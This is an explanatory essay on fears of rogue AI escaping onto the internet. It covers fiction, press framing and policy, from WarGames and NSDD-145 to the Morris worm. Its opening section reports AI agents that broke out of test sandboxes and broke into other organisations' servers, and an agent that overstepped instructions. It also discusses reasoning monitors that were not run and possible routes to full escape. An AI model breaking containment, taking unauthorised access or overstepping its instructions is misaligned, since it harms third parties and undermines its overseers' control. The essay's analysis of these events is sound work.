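# Fear of a rogue AI loose on the internet: fiction, news and policy

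## What it means for an AI to escape

A rogue AI, loosely defined, is an AI system that acts outside what its operators authorised. Some writers reserve the phrase for a system with its own aims, so people dispute the label. The public's picture of a rogue AI comes from films and novels in which an AI escapes its makers' control, spreads across the internet and can't be switched off. News reports now apply that picture to real events.

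The best known of those events came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had got onto the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), called it a development "once seen only in science fiction". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, repeated "went rogue" in its first sentence. Others saw a badly run test. In *Fragments*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) likened the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the model builders for not having enough controls. Scientific American published both versions. One of its articles quoted the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward as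 saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it", while *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* described an agent that "ran amok".

These accounts agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about who was responsible and whether anything escaped. The second question depends on what an AI physically is and where it runs.

### Models, agents and sandboxes

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. If the developer keeps the model private, the file stays on machines that the developer owns or rents. A person who types a question into a chatbot sends text to those machines and gets text back, but does not receive the file.

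An agent is a model set up to take actions on computers over many steps. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, which developers call a harness, picks out the commands in the text, runs them on a computer and passes the results back to the model, which then writes the next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. The computer that runs the commands is usually separate from the one that holds the weights, and in a test it is usually a sandbox, an isolated environment for training or testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions. OpenAI restricts what code can run in them and, for some tasks, turns off internet access. However, agents could still reach an internal service for installing software packages, and they got out through it.

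It is slightly misleading to picture the AI as sitting inside the sandbox, because its commands run there but its weights are elsewhere. An escape changes which computers the agent's commands can reach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) makes this point about the July event. The weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so as a last resort somebody could have shut down the right machines. That is a real difference from the films, but it offers limited reassurance, because somebody has to know there is a reason to shut them down. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eight days after its agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Cutting the power at OpenAI also would not have removed code that the agents had already started on other companies' machines.

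### Four kinds of rogue activity

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut (2026) separates four things that people now lump together: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, he wrote that the first two had happened and called the other two "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery. An AI that breaks in is doing what human criminals already do every day. Sourbut puts the damage from human crime of this kind at trillions of dollars a year worldwide but still calls the problem largely manageable, because much of cyberdefence consists of finding weaknesses as soon as attackers do and patching them.

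In a breakout, an agent's actions reach beyond its sandbox while the model still runs on its developer's machines. Breakouts get confused with break-ins partly because the July agents did both, first breaking out of OpenAI's sandbox and then breaking in to Hugging Face. But either can happen without the other. Fortune (2026) describes a breakout with no break-in, in which Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, got out of a sandbox during safety testing and used the internet access it had gained to email a researcher about a task. After the July news, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. The models hadn't needed to break out, because a misconfiguration had left internet access on in those tests, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute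 for Security and Technology (IST).

Films about rogue AI depict full escape, in which the AI runs on hardware that its developer does not control and cannot switch off. This requires a copy of the weights to reach outside machines powerful enough to run it. Shutting down the original would then leave the copy running. Nolan (2026) makes the same distinction in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, writing that OpenAI could still identify and control its model, and that a model nobody could locate or shut off would be a different problem. If an escaped AI then made working copies of itself on more machines without human help, that would be self-replication. Much simpler programs called worms already spread by themselves from computer to computer over a network, and they need no intelligence to do so.

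An AI insider does harm without escaping, by abusing the legitimate access it already has to an organisation's files, code or controls. The classic fictional example is HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer that kills members of its crew to protect the mission. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, starts from that film to describe "a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals". Sourbut classes this as hypothetical, but the line between hypothetical and real looks less firm here than for full escape. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that in May 2026, before the Hugging Face affair became public, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, catalogued 44 incidents of agents inside leading AI companies knowingly overstepping their instructions. Overstepping an instruction falls far short of holding a settled, concealed position inside an institution,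 but it is at least the same sort of misconduct.

Policy documents use a further term, loss of control, for AI systems operating outside anyone's control where control is hard or impossible to regain. The July event does not meet that definition, and OpenAI describes "real loss of control" as something that more capable models could allow. IST nevertheless places the July event and two other incidents at Level 2 of its Loss of Control Risk Schema. A reader who sees the phrase without the scale could easily think that nobody could stop the models.

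"Escape" is an even looser term. Headlines seldom specify what got out or what it left, and they use the same word whether an agent's commands leave a sandbox or the developer's network, the weights leave the developer's hardware, or a system leaves human control without moving anywhere. The University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026), a notice from its law faculty, shifts from one meaning to another in a single sentence, saying that if agents can escape their sandbox, they may be able to survive on various hosts around the internet. This skips the step of copying the weights to outside hardware, which did not happen in July.

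Micah Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, found a second ambiguity by sorting the year's headlines by what had failed. In the OpenAI case, agents exploited flaws in their containment. In Anthropic's case, somebody had set up an evaluation incorrectly. A third story, about the firm Pillar Security and the coding tool Cursor, involved misplaced trust between an agent and the computer hosting it. The fourth was a controlled study using a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set out to see what a system will do. Headlines usually omit both how the AI extended its reach, which Miner's categories describe, and where that reach ended up, which Sourbut's types describe.

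### How a frame points to a remedy

Communication scholars call this kind of selective telling a frame. In Robert Entman's definition, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces, framing means selecting certain parts of a situation and making them stand out in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a recommended treatment. For escape stories, the cause, the culprit and the remedy matter most. A frame need not contain any false statements, because it works through emphasis.

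Suppose a legislator hears that the machine rebelled. The most prominent facts are then that the agents found previously unknown flaws, pooled their work across tests meant to be separate, and did things no human had directed. The legislator would see the model as the cause and blame the machine, or perhaps the whole enterprise of building such machines. The natural remedies would restrict AI itself, through a ceiling on capability, a ban, or a kill switch (a technical and legal means of shutting a system down on command). Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reasoned this way in the ABC News story. He took the event as a warning "to not make them smarter", which he thought would probably need global collaboration.

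Now suppose the legislator hears that the company was careless. This version rests on different facts, most of them from OpenAI. The company ran the tests with reduced safeguards. It had built monitors to scan its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. By its own estimate, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In this version the company is at fault, so the remedies are those lawmakers apply to firms: containment standards, compulsory monitoring, incident reports, and liability to outsiders whom a test harms. Zahra Timsah, who runs the AI governance company i-GENTIC AI, compared such protections to seat belts and brakes, which belong in a car before anyone drives it. A law of this kind could leave models' capabilities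 unrestricted.

The two versions conflict most over liability. Negligence generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable care. An account in which the machine did something nobody could have predicted helps the defendant, while one in which engineers lowered the protections and missed the warnings helps the plaintiff. Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the word “rogue” for much the same reason, arguing that it lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility.

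Still, a frame suggests a remedy without ruling out others. Someone who blames the company may also want a kill switch, and OpenAI's own account lists both misbehaviour learned in training and missing safeguards among the causes. There are also more than two frames. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) described the event as an accident, with a cause but hardly anyone to blame. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful. On that view, the first step is to discount the alarm.

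The effect of framing on survey respondents is weak evidence that a frame changed a law. *Prologue--Framing public life*, an introduction to research on framing, cites the finding that people respond differently to two equivalent risk scenarios depending on how the problem is presented. That is good evidence about individuals who hear one version and answer. Legislators, however, hear many versions over months from staff, agencies, companies and campaigners, and bargain over the result.

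### Three routes from story to policy

The most obvious way for a story to affect policy is to put a matter on the agenda, so that officials start working on it. Showing this requires a dated record of inactivity before the story (no hearings, memos or drafts), activity after it, and evidence that ties the change to the story, such as minutes, letters or testimony from people who were in the room. The sequence alone is not enough, and it is easy to get wrong. The Associated Press report on the July hack mentions an executive order by President Trump that set up federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems before release. Trump signed the order in June, before the hack, but a hurried reader could take it for a response. According to the same report, the hack led to "renewed" calls for regulation, which means the people making them already had the matter on their agenda.

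A story can also influence which measures officials choose when they already plan to act. Evidence of this would be a series of dated drafts in which a provision appears after the story and fits the story better than the technical record. For example, a bill on testing standards might gain a shutdown clause the week after headlines about an unstoppable machine. A drafter would still need to confirm the connection, because an agency or outside expert might have asked for the clause for other reasons.

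Alternatively, the story may only supply wording for a policy already under way. In that case, early drafts contain the same operative provisions as the final text, and the story appears in the title, preamble or speeches without affecting the law's content. The wording may still have won votes, but that is a separate claim, which requires testimony from legislators who say they changed their minds and explain why.

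Testimony about any of the three routes needs some care, because officials like a good anecdote. A recollection years later that a film prompted a policy is weaker evidence than a memo written the same week. Real incidents add another difficulty, because an event can change policy regardless of how people describe it. By late August OpenAI was building more isolated sandboxes and had put its largest planned training run on hold. The company attributed its tighter safeguards to the incident and to the abilities of a forthcoming model, and both reasons would have existed even if no newspaper had printed the word "rogue". The influence of fiction is easier to isolate because there is no real incident behind the story. If the record shows only that a policy followed a story, the story's influence is an assumption, however closely the two match.

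## Escape stories in fiction, and two films that reached presidents

Fiction writers were describing unstoppable programs that moved through computer networks by the mid-1970s, decades before any real AI could attempt to escape. Hardly anyone outside universities and the armed forces had used a network then. Writers have disagreed ever since about what kind of thing escapes and whether anyone should want to stop it.

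### From the tapeworm to the Entity

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a network and an unstoppable program, but no AI. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, is on the run from a government centre for gifted children, in a United States where one data network holds everybody's records. He survives by entering codes over the telephone that give him new identities. At the end he deliberately releases a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through the network and publishes what officials and companies have kept secret. The authorities can't remove it without taking down the network, which the country can no longer run without. Brunner treats the tapeworm's success as good news. Computer scientists later borrowed his word, shortened to "worm", for real programs that spread by themselves, the most famous of which got loose in 1988.

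In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute, which belongs to a rich family, wants to merge with the family's other AI, which the law forbids. A police force named after the mathematician Alan Turing watches for AIs that try to become more intelligent, and the AIs' builders wire in hardware that will destroy them if they do. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it recruits people to do it. A hacker named Case breaks through the family's defences with a powerful virus, while his accomplices force their way into the family's home in orbit to get the password that will free the machine. When three Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills the agents. The two AIs merge, and nobody can unplug the new being because, by its own account, it has become the entire network. It has little interest in people and is soon talking to another of its kind near Alpha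 Centauri.

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the armed forces themselves release Skynet, a defence AI. A virus is crippling civilian networks and has begun to reach military ones, and senior officers press an Air Force general to connect Skynet so that it can remove the virus. But Skynet created the virus, and once connected, it seizes the military's machines and starts a nuclear war. In the last part of the film, the heroes race to a mountain bunker to blow up Skynet's central core, but they find an old fallout shelter instead. Skynet has no core, because it is software running on millions of ordinary computers in offices and student bedrooms. The film never explains how Skynet survives a war that would destroy many of those computers and the power stations that supply them.

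In *Transcendence* (2014), anti-technology extremists shoot the researcher Will Caster with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife, Evelyn, and a friend copy his mind into a computer, creating the film's AI. As the extremists close in on the hardware, Evelyn connects the AI to the internet and it escapes. It makes a fortune on the financial markets and spends the money on an underground data centre in the desert. By then, destroying any one machine would not stop it. The friend writes a virus, Evelyn agrees to carry it, and the AI takes it in when it uploads her. The virus destroys the AI but also shuts down the internet and the electricity supply around the world.

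In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a cyberweapon called the Entity develops a will of its own. It gets into the networks of banks, armed forces and intelligence agencies and can fake anything that appears on a screen, so American officials copy their files on typewriters. The Entity can't simply be switched off, but its original source code is in a sunken Russian submarine, behind a lock with a two-part key, and whoever reaches the code could control the Entity or destroy it. Governments want to control it, while the hero, Ethan Hunt, wants to destroy it. In the 2025 sequel, his team traps it in a storage device.

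### What the films take for granted

The three films share several assumptions. The AI that escapes is a single mind with its own aim. It copies itself about as fast as a person can send an email, and it can run on almost any computer, although the AI in *Transcendence* has to buy some hardware. The characters also believe that one object or act, such as a virus or a lost piece of source code, would destroy it, but in *Terminator 3* they are wrong. The novels fit this pattern less well. Brunner's worm has no mind, and particular restraints in particular hardware hold Wintermute back for most of the book. Neither author supplies a remedy.

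These assumptions make better films because they give the audience a single villain to hate and the hero a decisive act at the end. They fit poorly with the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which involved several agents, no copying of weights and no single act that would have ended it.

Cambridge researchers Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four matching pairs. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process, hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant, and hope that AI will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. The fourth pair, the one relevant to escape stories, is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will turn on them.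 Cave and Dihal argue that the difference between hope and fear in each pair depends on control. *Dead Reckoning* includes both halves of the last pair in its plot, as the governments chasing the key think the Entity would make an excellent weapon if somebody could control it. In *Terminator 3*, the generals connect Skynet for much the same reason.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, including scientists, film scholars, journalists and politicians. One analysis presented there drew on a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. The report also explains that most fictional AIs have bodies because film-makers need something to photograph and actors are good at playing people. An AI loose on the internet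 is therefore an awkward subject for film, and film-makers have given it a robot assassin in *Terminator 3*, Johnny Depp's face in *Transcendence* and a human henchman in *Dead Reckoning*. Audiences could easily end up thinking of the AI as a person hiding in the network.

The plot is also popular for reasons that have little to do with computers. Conflict holds attention, a story about a perfect world is dull, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Not every fictional machine is hostile. The society's announcement of the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Japanese characters such as Doraemon, a robot cat who is more friend than threat. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the writer Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI acquiring a will to survive reveal more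 about people than about language models. A plot's popularity is not evidence for or against it happening, and Gefter's argument needs support from what models actually do.

The Royal Society's report describes two ways such stories could produce bad law. Policymakers may respond to a story because it resonates with the public, or the story may sway the policymakers themselves. Either way, false fears could lead them to over-regulate, or to spend time on something that needs no regulation. Duller problems, such as the robustness of digital infrastructure, might then get less attention because they are harder to turn into a compelling story. At the workshop on nuclear power, however, some participants credited fear with helping to build safety into the industry's culture. All this is plausible, but the report is a write-up of discussions, not a systematic review, so it is better at describing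 how stories could influence policy than at showing that they did. The best-documented case of a film affecting computer policy, from 1983, undercuts the point about dull problems, because the film led a president to ask about the security of government computers.

### *WarGames* and the president's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager named David Lightman has his computer dial phone numbers one after another in search of a games company. One number belongs to a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He gets in through a back door left by its designer and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer doesn't distinguish the game from reality and starts searching for the launch codes for real missiles. A general wants to unplug it, but an official explains that the computers in the missile silos would treat the shutdown as a sign that NORAD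 had been destroyed, and launch. Lightman finally has the machine play noughts and crosses against itself until it concludes that nuclear war, like that game, has no winner.

In the film, nobody can switch off the dangerous computer, but it never escapes from NORAD. The trouble comes in from outside, over a telephone line. People tend to forget this. Purdue cyberTAP, a cybersecurity group at Purdue University, introduces the film as a warning that people may one day be unable to stop the technology they have created. Someone with that worry would want limits on what machines may decide, but Washington responded to the threat of intruders like Lightman, with better computer security and a law against breaking in.

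In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reconstructed the events from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. *WarGames* opened on June 3, 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it the next night at Camp David. The Reagan Library's list of his film viewings confirms the date. He saw it so soon because Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters, knew the family. The Reagans had been regular guests at Lasker's parents' dinner parties, and he recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that he had arranged the screening by calling the First Lady's office.

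On Wednesday, June 8, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his notes and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, and he described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, the most senior officer in the armed forces, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. president, the problem is much worse than you think." By Kaplan's account, the question set off a series of memos and studies that ended 15 months later, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on the security of the government's telecommunications and computers.

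Reagan's question could have meant "could a stranger break into our computers?" or "could a computer start a war by accident?", an ambiguity the usual account leaves out. Mark Weinberg, a White House press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan had asked much the same thing when the film ended, and he took her to be asking about a malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. The Washington Times (2018) also reported that the film stayed with the president as a warning about accidental war. But Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and reasoned that those countries could one day do the same to the United States, so his answer was about break-ins.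 If the question had gone to the officers in charge of the missiles, they might well have taken it to be about launch procedures.

Latham could answer within a week because others had studied the problem years before. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, wrote a paper on the risks of connecting computers to one another. He argued that a computer in a locked room was reasonably safe, but that once many people could reach it from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get into both secret and ordinary files. Few people acted on the warning. Ware was also a friend of Latham's and sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board. When Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, wondered whether their plot was plausible, RAND's press office happened to send them to Ware. He told them that NORAD's computer was supposed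 to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends.

Through the film, an expert's warning reached a president whom the expert had not reached by ordinary means. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in cinema, calls this the "*WarGames* Effect", in which scientists advise on a frightening film hoping the fear it causes will win support for dealing with a problem they already take seriously. That description fits several of his examples, such as the advisers on the asteroid films of 1998. It fits Ware less well because, according to Kaplan, two screenwriters came to Ware with a technical question and he answered it.

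### What the documents add to the story

Declassified papers support part of this account and complicate the rest. The earliest is a routing sheet dated September 7, 1983, attached to the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft of what became NSDD-145. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked Vessey his question, and worked from a draft the NSA had prepared. The CIA official who wrote the sheet noted that including computers was a significant change of scope and described the NSA's role as controversial, but did not mention *WarGames*.

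That omission proves little, since an official who was warning his superiors about a rival agency had no reason to mention a film the president had watched. The dates fit Kaplan's account, because computers entered the policy in the summer after the screening. But they would fit just as well if an agency already responsible for protecting communications had seen a chance to take on computers too. The 1983 draft was already well developed, with a senior steering group, an interagency committee and a large role for the NSA's director. Its description of the threat included "interception, unauthorized electronic access", words that remained in the final text.

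The next few months look like a contest between agencies. According to CIA notes from February 1984, the agency's deputy director had got computer security removed, leaving a draft about communications alone. The NSA then restored it in a new version containing, in the words of one note, "all the things we were against in the earlier version." This suggests that the president's interest had not settled the matter, since the CIA was able to remove the subject he had asked about.

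Reagan signed the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145), on September 17, 1984. It treats foreign intelligence as the main threat, saying that foreign nations were exploiting electronic systems extensively and that terrorists and criminals could do so too. The published text doesn't mention teenage hackers, nuclear launch or machines that act on their own. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters of *WarGames* and was a model for Lightman, told MEL Magazine that after the film the government put more humans in the loop and took weapons systems offline. He called this the film's true legacy. The directive counts against his claim because it ordered neither change, though the armed forces may have made them separately.

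Kaplan overstates the directive's reach when he writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, "government, business and personal". The directive gave the NSA's director power to approve security standards and assess government systems, but officials were only to encourage, advise and assist private companies. The director also could not examine another department's facilities without that department's approval.

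Even so, a military intelligence agency had gained a say over civilian computers, and Congress objected. Worry grew after October 1986, when the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) extended the system further into material that was not secret. The policy also shows that the structure set up by the directive was operating, although MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns kept its main committee from ever forming. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the opposition, which resulted in the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, the job of setting standards for unclassified federal computers. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony from Congress's audit office, noted that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose.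 The two sides mostly agreed that the government should protect its computers but disagreed over who would do it. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's directive with a revised one, as a letter from the National Security Council (1992) confirms.

On this evidence, *WarGames* probably helped put computer security on the president's agenda. Reagan asked his question on a known date, in front of a room full of witnesses, and got an answer. Kaplan's interviews connect the question to the studies that followed, but participants made that connection decades later, which weakens it. The evidence that the film shaped the directive's contents is much weaker, because the NSA wrote the early draft and the 1977 policy was the starting point. Weinberg told MEL Magazine it was "just not true" that films had changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, but he was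 not discussing computer security, and he accepted that *WarGames* had stayed on the president's mind.

### The film in Congress

Legislators used the film more openly. In September 1983 a House science subcommittee opened a hearing on computer security by showing about four minutes of *WarGames*. It then heard from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into real computers in the previous months, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The subcommittee published its report the following April. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found Reagan's directive broadly in line with that report's recommendations.

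Congress passed the first federal law against computer break-ins in October 1984, as part of a large crime bill. The law made it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation to obtain national defence secrets or people's financial records, or to interfere with a government machine. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 broadened these offences. It has been amended many times and remains the main federal law against hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that clips from *WarGames* had played at key committee hearings, and that lawmakers had described the film as a realistic depiction of the threat they were legislating against. He believed that both the directive and the anti-hacking bills responded directly to the film.

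Calling the computer crime bills a "direct response" to WarGames overstates the film's influence. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal bill in 1977, before Lasker and Parkes began writing the script, and several states had passed their own laws. The issue was already on the agenda, though it had stalled. By the autumn of 1983 Congress also had to consider the 414s, whose break-ins would have alarmed people even without the film. The effects of the film and the break-ins are hard to separate, because reporters compared the break-ins to the film and legislators showed the film to explain them.

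The film clearly gave Congress a way to present the problem. Four minutes of Matthew Broderick at a keyboard showed members who might never have used a modem how automatic dialling worked. The footage also presented hacking from the victim's side, as an outsider entering a system without permission. The laws of 1984 and 1986 punish that conduct, but so did Ribicoff's earlier bill, which suggests that lawmakers had chosen the remedy before they had the film to illustrate the problem. The film may still have won votes for that remedy, but showing this would take testimony from legislators, and Bankston is a lawyer looking back more than thirty years later.

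### Biden and the Entity

Forty years after Reagan's screening, President Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David, but this computer was a rogue AI loose on the world's networks. The screening became public on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI.

Boak and O'Brien's Associated Press story *Biden signing new AI order* (2023) reports that Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning* one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the reporters that if the president had not been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in it. The remark is a joke, or close to one, and it implies that Biden was already worried.

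Within days, news outlets were describing the film as a cause of the order. Fortune (2023), which had carried the original story, reported on November 1 that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The radio station WFMK said the film had partially inspired the order. The A.V. Club went furthest. Its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, contradicts Reed's remark, although the article mentions Biden's earlier meetings with advisers.

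Those meetings are the main reason to doubt that the film mattered much. Boak and O'Brien describe months of preparation, during which Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. In June 2023, the month before *Dead Reckoning* opened, he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Reed gave other reasons for the president's alarm, including fake images of Biden and his dog, and software that can imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. The reporters connect those fakes to the labelling of AI-generated content, but they don't connect the film to any particular measure.

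The order's contents also suggest that the film had little influence on it. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write testing standards, and dealt with privacy, civil rights and workers' rights. It included no shutdown mechanism, which a viewer worried about the Entity might have asked for. Its definition of the most powerful models does resemble the film, because it covers models that could evade human control through deception. But the White House had already published voluntary commitments on July 21, nine days after the film's US release, in which AI companies promised to examine whether models could copy themselves. Officials and companies must have been negotiating that text before the film reached cinemas.

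The film therefore did not put AI on Biden's agenda or supply the order's wording, and nothing in the public record suggests that it changed what he ordered. It gave an official a good line for reporters and may have added to a worry Biden already had. Stronger evidence about its influence would require at least the date of the screening, which Boak and O'Brien don't give, and drafts of the order from before and after it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

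## The Morris worm and its successors

Five years after *WarGames*, a real program got loose on the internet. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of November 2, 1988, and could not call it back. Shortly after midnight, Andy Sudduth, who managed computers at Harvard, posted the message "There may be a virus loose on the Internet." *Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and claffy's study of a later outbreak, reproduces it.

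Morris's program was a worm rather than a virus, as the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford explained in *The Internet Worm Incident*. A virus in the strict sense needs a person's help, usually unwitting, to spread, and this program needed none. Two researchers at Xerox, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, had already written five worms in 1982 for harmless jobs such as posting announcements, but Xerox's researchers dropped the idea when they saw how bad a malfunction could be. Morris's worm was the first to spread across the internet unaided, and the first that most newspaper readers had heard of.

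### A demonstration that went wrong

The fullest official account of what Morris was trying to do is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to the ruling, he had discovered security flaws in widely used software and wanted to demonstrate how poorly people protected their networks. His worm was supposed to spread widely, take up little computing time and attract no attention. Friends told reporters instead that he had set himself an intellectual challenge, and Toohey (2025), in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*, writes that he wanted to count the computers on the network. The ruling carries more weight because it followed a trial, though a defendant would have reason to claim such a respectable motive.

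The worm overloaded machines because of a precaution Morris took against programmers blocking it. Several copies on one machine would slow the computer and reveal the worm, so he had the program check for an existing copy before installing another. He then worried that programmers would protect their computers by faking the sign of an existing copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would happen, and copies built up until the machines slowed to a halt. An administrator at the University of Chicago found that the worm had copied itself 85 times on one computer. Morris had also expected people to switch their machines off every week or two, which would have cleared the worm from memory, but the copies piled up within hours.

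The first reports came in at about nine in the evening, and by early morning the worm was on machines at most of the country's major research centres. Morris saw what was happening and contacted Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. They sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network and the instructions arrived too late to help. Sudduth told the Washington Post that "the nets were like molasses."

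The worm destroyed no files and stole no secrets, but its victims lost computing time and a great deal of staff time. GAO (1989) reported losses of $72,500 at one NASA centre and $100,000 at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Nobody knew the national total, which one researcher estimated at anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million.

### Six thousand computers and a rampage

No official body ever counted the computers that the worm infected. Most accounts say 6,000, but GAO found little basis for that figure. Someone at MIT had reportedly estimated that the worm had reached 10 per cent of the institute's machines, and someone else had applied that percentage to the whole internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. But the worm ran only on certain models from two manufacturers, and other sites did not own them in the same proportion as MIT. A Harvard researcher who informally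 surveyed users on more than one campus over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

By then the number was already well established. It appears in a November 5 story in Online Today's *The Robert Morris Worm Case*, a collection of reports from an electronic news service. GAO itself printed "up to 6,000" in its opening summary and explained the weakness of the estimate only much later in the report. Toohey was still repeating the number, along with the 10 per cent figure, thirty-seven years later.

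Other figures did not last. On November 4, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Bug Invades Systems Throughout U.S* (1988) quoted an MIT vice president who spoke of hundreds of infected computers. A day later, the headline of the newspaper's *Computer Virus Probe Turns to Grad Student* (1988) said an "unprecedented rampage" had affected 70,000 workstations. The article itself said that the virus had affected hundreds of institutions "with as many as 70,000 work stations", a figure that may well be a count of every machine those institutions owned.

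Much of the vocabulary of the July 2026 headlines was already in use in 1988. Online Today wrote of a "rogue program" that had ripped through the networks. The New York Times reporter John Markoff also used the phrase in *The Computer Jam* (1988), though he explained that the same class of software could do useful work. The Los Angeles Times called the program "diabolical", and an official at the National Science Foundation called it "a mean-spirited, vicious thing". In January 1988, before the worm existed, McLellan wrote in *Computer Systems Under Siege* (1988) that viruses on personal computers "could be a science-fiction nightmare come to life", much the same comparison that the Associated Press made about OpenAI's agents. Journalists in 1988 applied "rogue" to a program that could do nothing except copy itself, so the word does not tell a reader much about how intelligent a program is.

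News coverage soon shifted the blame from the machine to a person. On November 5, Markoff's *Author of Computer 'Virus' Is Son Of N.S.A. Expert on Data Security* (1988) named Morris as the worm's author and revealed that his father was a senior government specialist in computer security. Officials had warned the defence secretary about the story the day before, in a note that the Department of Defense (1988) attached to a transcript of its press briefing. "The kid simply put us out of action," a government expert said in Time's *The Kid Put Us Out of Action*. Attention then turned to what should be done with Morris.

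### A conviction and an emergency team

The FBI opened a full criminal investigation within a week. Prosecutors relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the anti-hacking law whose history includes the *WarGames* clips. GAO was unsure the act would work, because nobody had tried it on a virus and it was unclear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its use. A jury still convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

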